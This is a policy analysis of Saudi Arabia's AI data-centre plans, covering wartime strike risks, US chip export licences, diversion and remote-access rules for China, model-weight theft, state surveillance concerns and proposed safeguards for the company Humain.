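In early March 2026, during the US-Israeli war with Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain. This was the first time military action had disrupted a major American technology company's services, according to Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*. He reports no strike on a Saudi data centre, and Amazon had not yet opened its cloud region in the kingdom.

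Saudi sites face similar dangers. In September 2019 drones and missiles hit the oil plants at Abqaiq and Khurais and briefly halved the country's oil output. Saudi Arabia and the United States blamed Iran, which denied responsibility. Abqaiq is a short drive from Dammam, where Humain is building, and Microsoft's three sites are in the same province. Neom is much farther from Iran, but the Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen, have fired missiles at the Israeli city of Eilat, which is farther from them than Neom. An attacker could also shut down a data centre by hitting the power station or desalination plant it depends on.

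Soliman, a senior fellow at the Middle East Institute in Washington, is fairly confident that the Gulf states can defend their data centres. Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones by 6 May. About 95 percent of them failed to hit anything, but 403 did. At that rate, about five of every 100 drones launched at a campus would get through.

Soliman recommends spreading capacity over several locations and giving each site backup power and cooling. Humain instead plans to put up to 1.5 GW on one campus at Neom. Soliman also warns that the status of a data centre that runs military AI is unclear under the laws of war. Humain would make its civilian customers less safe if it ran military AI in the buildings that serve them.

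### Insurance and investment since the war

Many commercial insurance policies exclude war. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war cover in the Gulf rose nineteenfold after the fighting began, to $5 million for $100 million of cover. They also tested how the war could affect the UAE, which ranks first in peacetime, with returns about 3.5 percent above those in the United States.

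In the milder scenario, the war delays construction by six months, raises building costs other than IT equipment by 10 percent and adds a yearly insurance premium of 0.5 percent of the capital invested. The UAE then falls 1.7 percent behind the United States. In the harsher scenario, the delay is a year, those building costs rise by 20 percent and the premium is 1 percent, which puts the UAE in sixth place, 7.8 percent behind. An 18-month delay without the other costs would leave it fourth, so insurance and construction costs account for much of its decline in the harsher scenario. The 1 percent premium is still only a fifth of the quoted wartime rate, although an owner might insure just part of a site and rates can fall once fighting stops. Saudi Arabia could expect the same kinds of costs, but the model does not estimate how large they would be there.

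Soliman argues that the strikes did not end the Gulf's AI plans because the region's main attractions remain. Its governments can invest for decades and accept losses that would alarm private shareholders. Energy is cheap, and the Gulf is close to large markets. Data takes 25 to 40 milliseconds to travel to South Asia and back, compared with 150 to 200 from the American east coast. Soliman relies partly on conversations with Gulf officials, who have good reason to sound determined. He also found that some American companies were waiting to see how the war would end.

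His argument about capital is weaker for Saudi Arabia than for the UAE because PIF now wants its companies to depend less on state money. Humain will need lenders and shareholders, who do price in the risk of war.

Events since May mostly support Soliman. Amazon has kept to its Saudi schedule. At the end of August it confirmed the December opening and set a 2028 date for its joint capacity with Humain, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026). The start of construction at Neom, the preliminary agreement with Nebius and the deal with the unnamed American customer also came after the strikes. Humain's November financing is weaker evidence of private investors' confidence, because the money came from a state fund.

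## Does putting advanced AI chips in Saudi Arabia make AI harder to govern?

Saudi Arabia cannot buy the most advanced AI chips without the US government's consent, because American companies design them and US law controls their export. Critics worry that once the chips arrive, China might get hold of them or use them remotely, that someone might steal the AI models running on them, and that the Saudi state might use the chips against its own people or to pressure American companies.

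### US policy since 2023

The Biden administration tightened chip controls in 2023 and, in January 2025, published the AI diffusion rule, a plan to license chip exports worldwide. The rule gave some countries unlimited access, blocked others such as China, and put Gulf states in a middle tier with limited access, according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. Trusted companies from allied countries could keep at most 25 percent of their AI compute outside that group of allies, and less than 7 percent in any single country outside it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

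President Trump's officials dropped the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply. Large chip deals with Gulf states followed during his tour of the region, and Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* noted that much about their terms was still unknown. On 19 November 2025, Humain received its export licence, which allows it to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* makes this conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but does not spell them out. G42, an AI company in the UAE, received the same allowance.

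In July 2026 the United States let the UAE government and approved companies there buy AI chips without a licence, as Freifeld (2026) reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026) reported that no other Middle Eastern state has that status, not even Israel. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, found it unclear what Washington got in return. Saudi buyers still need licences, so the US government can attach conditions to each sale.

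### How much compute does the licence allow?

Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that by December 2025 OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 Nvidia GB200 chips, which are close relatives of the GB300. The site had more than 200 MW of computing capacity, or roughly 2 kilowatts (kW) a chip. At that rate, 35,000 chips need about 70 MW, and the 600,000 chips in Humain's three-year plan with Nvidia, some of them for sites in the United States, would need about 1.2 GW. Newer chips may need more. The 84 MW Humain announced in October 2026 is about 3.1 kW a chip.

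The licence therefore covers about a third as many chips as one American site already had. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe even a 100 MW data centre as large but no longer big enough for training at the frontier. That compares it with what the leading companies use, and a smaller cluster can still train a strong model. If each licensed chip performs 2.5 quadrillion operations a second and the cluster achieves 40 percent of that, 35,000 chips would perform 10^26 operations in about a month. Above that amount of training, the diffusion rule would have controlled a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Humain would also need experienced researchers, good data and good methods, which are harder to buy than chips.

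Humain may soon need a larger allowance. Its October plan includes 21,000 next-generation chips, each of which should count as more than one GB300. Together with the plan's 6,000 current chips, they could use up the allowance of 35,000, unless the American customer for much of that capacity has its own licence.

### Diversion to China

Diversion means moving chips to a buyer or country barred from having them, in breach of the terms of sale. A company might order more chips than its data centre can hold and ship the rest onward, or sell chips and then report them as installed.

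Senate Democrats (2025) raised this danger in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. The eight signatories, including Elizabeth Warren and Chuck Schumer, wrote that Saudi Arabia and the UAE had worked with the Chinese technology company Huawei, held exercises with China's armed forces and built relationships with Chinese military universities. They feared that the Chinese military could use Gulf data centres to train models and deploy them against American troops. These ties would give China opportunities, but the letter cites no case of chips moving from Saudi Arabia to China.

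Jensen Huang, who stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, acknowledged in testimony to Congress that chips are smuggled to China, according to Arab News' *Nvidia chief admits chip smuggling to China* (2026). KSL reports that a source told Reuters that organised smuggling ran through countries including Malaysia, Singapore and the UAE. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Lutnick found a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Saudi Arabia's absence from that list is only weak evidence that diversion is unlikely there, because Lutnick was extending licensing to new countries and Saudi buyers already needed licences. The kingdom also had few advanced chips to divert until 2026.

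David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, has argued that critics exaggerate the danger. He said in June 2025 that AI chips come in server racks that are eight feet tall and weigh two tons, so nobody can carry them off in a briefcase and an inspector can easily check that they are still there. This is a good argument for a large, known site that inspectors can enter, but it is less convincing for smaller servers that pass through several resellers.

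Washington has also allowed more direct chip sales to China, which weakens the objection that Saudi Arabia's chips could be diverted there. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, began to consider sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and less advanced chips case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). In November the Financial Times reported that the US had approved sales of Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, according to Arab News' *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports* (2026). However, the GB300 is more powerful than the H200, so a diverted shipment of GB300s would still give a Chinese company chips that the January policy doesn't cover.

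### Remote access

A Chinese company can also use chips remotely by renting time on them. For years US export rules did not prohibit this. BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud did not count as an export, and repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company's subsidiary in Riyadh needed a licence to buy advanced chips, a requirement BIS reaffirmed in May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026). But the subsidiary could rent the same chips from a Saudi data centre, unless the data centre's own licence forbade it.

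A new rule narrowed this gap on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said it was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips. Suppliers of advanced chips now need a licence if they know that the data centre will provide "significant" compute to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule applies worldwide and covers later changes in how a data centre uses its chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers on this scale have 90 days to get a licence.

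The threshold is low by Humain's standards. The government scores chips by multiplying their speed by the length of the numbers they process, and the rule applies above a total score of 12 million. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them would reach the limit. Humain's 35,000 GB300s would score at least a hundred times the limit, so without a further licence Humain could rent Chinese companies no more than about 1 percent of that capacity.

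Humain's AMD machines already serve customers "in the Kingdom and beyond", according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Humain has to find out who owns its foreign customers, because a Chinese company could rent the machines through a shell company in another country. The rule depends on what the supplier knows. The Washington Institute's *The Gulf Is America’s Next AI Security Test* (2026) warns that significant loopholes remain in the Gulf states.

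### Stolen models and seized buildings

To run a model in Riyadh, a company has to load the model's weights onto machines there. The weights of a very large model fit on a few ordinary hard drives, so a hacker or an employee with enough access could copy them. In the Twitter case, people close to the Saudi royal court paid an insider at the company, who gave up user data. The same method could be used to obtain model weights.

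Companies can reduce the risk of theft by encrypting model weights until they reach the chip, limiting who can log in and keeping their strongest models out of Saudi Arabia. They will have to rely on such measures and on licence conditions, because the November rule also removed the diffusion rule's export classification for model weights. A thief could keep using a stolen model indefinitely, though it would gradually fall behind newer ones.

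A host government could also seize the whole data centre. Saudi Arabia has no need to seize Humain's data centres, because the state already controls them through PIF and the oil company Aramco, which it also controls. Aramco joined PIF, previously the sole owner, when it completed a $2.6 billion purchase of 49 percent of Humain in November 2026, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026). Seizure would matter to the foreign companies that rent space from Humain or build their own sites, such as Amazon. Troops could take the building in an afternoon. If the company had kept the encryption keys abroad, it could make the models inside unusable, but the government would keep the chips and could run other models on them. It would then have trouble getting spare parts and replacing the servers, which companies typically do every three to six years.

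### Amodei's argument about repression

Autocrats have always needed people to carry out their orders, and some soldiers, police officers and clerks refuse to go beyond a certain point. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that AI could remove this limit. A government could use AI to read all the country's electronic communications, list everyone who disagrees with the government and, eventually, direct armed drones. He adds that non-democratic countries could seize large data centres within their borders and use the AI inside for their own ends.

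Amodei ranks this danger well below the danger from China, which develops advanced models itself and already runs a high-tech surveillance state. He also ranks it below the misuse of AI by democratic governments and just above the danger from AI companies. He says that most governments that pose this danger are less repressive than China's, and that running advanced models does not give them the ability to develop better ones. The passage does not name any Gulf country.

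Phillips-Robins and colleagues support part of this more relaxed view. They point out that a host country does not automatically control the models that foreign companies train or run there. They also note that AI systems need frequent updates to stay competitive, so an American supplier that discovered abuse could stop providing them.

Those limits matter less for domestic surveillance, which doesn't require the newest model. Suppose each of the kingdom's roughly 35 million residents wrote or spoke 7,500 words a day, or about 10,000 tokens, the pieces of text that models process. If one chip running a mid-sized model could read 10,000 tokens a second, about 400 chips could read everything, little more than 1 percent of the licensed number. Collecting the conversations would be much harder than reading them, but only an extremely low cap on chips would prevent this use. The government could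 also run a model that anyone can download, so no foreign company could cut off its access.

The point about human enforcers is more speculative. Software can identify critics, but people still have to arrest, try and imprison them, and Saudi Arabia has had no difficulty finding people to do this. AI would help the state most in finding critics, because the number of trained analysts now limits how many it can find.

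Anthropic's position on Gulf money is mixed. In 2024 it ruled out Saudi investors when FTX, a bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange, sold its stake in the company. In July 2025 WIRED published a memo in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar, although this would probably enrich "dictators". Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined a funding round that September. Amodei distinguished taking money from building large training clusters in the Middle East, which he still opposed. The distinction is reasonable, since a small shareholder cannot seize a data centre, but Anthropic may also benefit from it commercially because it competes with companies that build in the Gulf.

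### Are accidents more likely in an autocracy?

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that authoritarian governments are also more likely to cause AI accidents. They cite the Chernobyl disaster and the destruction of the Aral Sea. In both cases, Soviet officials set targets centrally, suppressed dissent and hesitated to report bad news. An engineer at Humain who found a model behaving dangerously might worry that reporting it would embarrass a company whose owners answer to the crown prince. Journalists would be unlikely to find out, and Saudi Arabia has no elected parliament that could hold a hearing.

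Democracies have had comparable failures. In 1986 engineers at Morton Thiokol, a NASA contractor, warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger. Their managers overruled them after NASA officials challenged the warning, and seven astronauts died. But a public commission explained what had gone wrong, and other engineers could learn from it. The difference in secrecy may therefore matter more after an accident than before it.

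The argument also applies more to countries that develop powerful models than to those that host them. If an American company trains a model at home and runs it in Dammam, its own staff will do most of the safety testing and American authorities can demand records. The risk would grow if Humain trained advanced models itself or gave its systems control over power grids or weapons.

AI companies in democracies concentrate power too. Google alone holds about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Its users did not elect its managers either, but they can sue the company, campaign against it and vote for politicians who promise to regulate it.

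### Bargaining power

A country that hosts data centres can pressure the companies that depend on them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare this to the influence of OPEC, the oil exporters' group. They think even a single-digit share of the world's AI compute would be enough to do real damage if the host could credibly threaten to take it offline. The Saudi government could delay permits or threaten a site's power supply if, for example, an American company refused to hand over a dissident's chat records.

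Saudi Arabia used oil as leverage in 1973, when it joined an embargo against the United States. Compute gives it much less leverage. The United States had about three-quarters of the world's most advanced AI clusters in 2025, and Humain's machines probably draw only tens of megawatts. Data centres also need new American chips every few years, whereas oil wells keep producing for decades. Threatening to withhold compute could drive tenants away permanently. Saudi Arabia would gain leverage if several American companies came to rely on Saudi sites at the scale planned for the 2030s.

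### What US and Saudi officials reply

The Commerce Department argues that the licences promote "American AI dominance". If Saudi companies build on American chips and software, they will depend on American suppliers and follow American technical standards. Trump's officials also argue that blanket restrictions push allies towards Chinese suppliers, and Sacks has said that Huawei would fill the gap.

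China can't yet supply many AI chips to other countries. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated that its AI chip production equaled only 1 to 4 percent of US output in 2025, and they expected 1 to 2 percent in 2026. Chinese companies would want most of those chips. The administration's argument becomes stronger if Chinese production grows, because switching is expensive for customers who have built their systems around one supplier's chips.

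Writing about sales to China, Amodei attacks a similar argument about spreading American technology. He compares it to selling North Korea nuclear weapons and boasting that Boeing made the casings. Unlike China, Saudi Arabia is an American security partner and is not competing to build the best models.

Soliman, who defended the Gulf's AI prospects after the Iranian strikes, also supports the licences. In *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, Soliman (2026) calls them a core part of Trump's "Compute Diplomacy" and argues that the United States needs Gulf capacity to outbuild China. Phillips-Robins and colleagues agree that the United States can't build everything at home, but they would prefer a coalition of democracies and warn against relying solely on "Gulf autocracies". The dispute is partly about time, because the Gulf offers land, capital and quick decisions now, while several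 European countries take around three years to bring a large site into operation. Soliman too wants Washington to publish the licence conditions.

Saudi officials mostly answer with assurances. Alswaha presents AI as the next stage of a partnership with the United States that began with oil. Amin has said that Humain will not buy equipment from Huawei. That promise covers only Humain's own network, and Huawei has run a cloud region in Saudi Arabia since 2023. Humain also has a strong commercial reason to prevent chip diversion, because losing access to American chips would ruin its plans.

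### Which safeguards apply to Humain?

Both supporters and critics of the deals have proposed safeguards. Lutnick told senators in June 2025 that allies could buy AI chips if an approved American company ran the data centre and its cloud service. Microsoft's 2024 partnership with G42 is an earlier model. The Biden administration required G42 to cut ties with Chinese technology companies for that partnership, according to CEPA's *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls*.

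| Safeguard | What it would do | Is it known to apply to Humain? |
|---|---|---|
| American operators | Keep access to machines and models in American hands | Not across the company. Humain runs its own cloud, although it also works with Amazon. |
| Inspections | Confirm that the chips are where Humain reports them to be | Unclear. The licence requires reporting, and BIS promises to monitor compliance, but neither has published details. |
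| Checks on customers | Stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of compute | Yes, under the November 2026 rule. |
| Cutting ties with Chinese suppliers | Reduce the risk of spying and diversion | Amin has made a promise about Huawei. It is unclear whether the licence requires it. |
| Caps on compute abroad | Keep most of a company's AI capacity in allied countries | No. The United States withdrew the diffusion rule. The licence limits only how many chips Humain may buy. |

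The customer checks screen for links to China and other embargoed countries, but they do not require Humain to refuse the Saudi Ministry of Interior as a customer. A licence could forbid using the chips for political surveillance, and the senators asked for human rights guardrails, but the Commerce Department mentions only security and reporting.

Any such condition would also need people to enforce it, and CEPA describes the responsible US agency as understaffed and underfunded. Inspectors would find it much harder to audit the data a model processes than to count server racks. BIS is taking public comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027.
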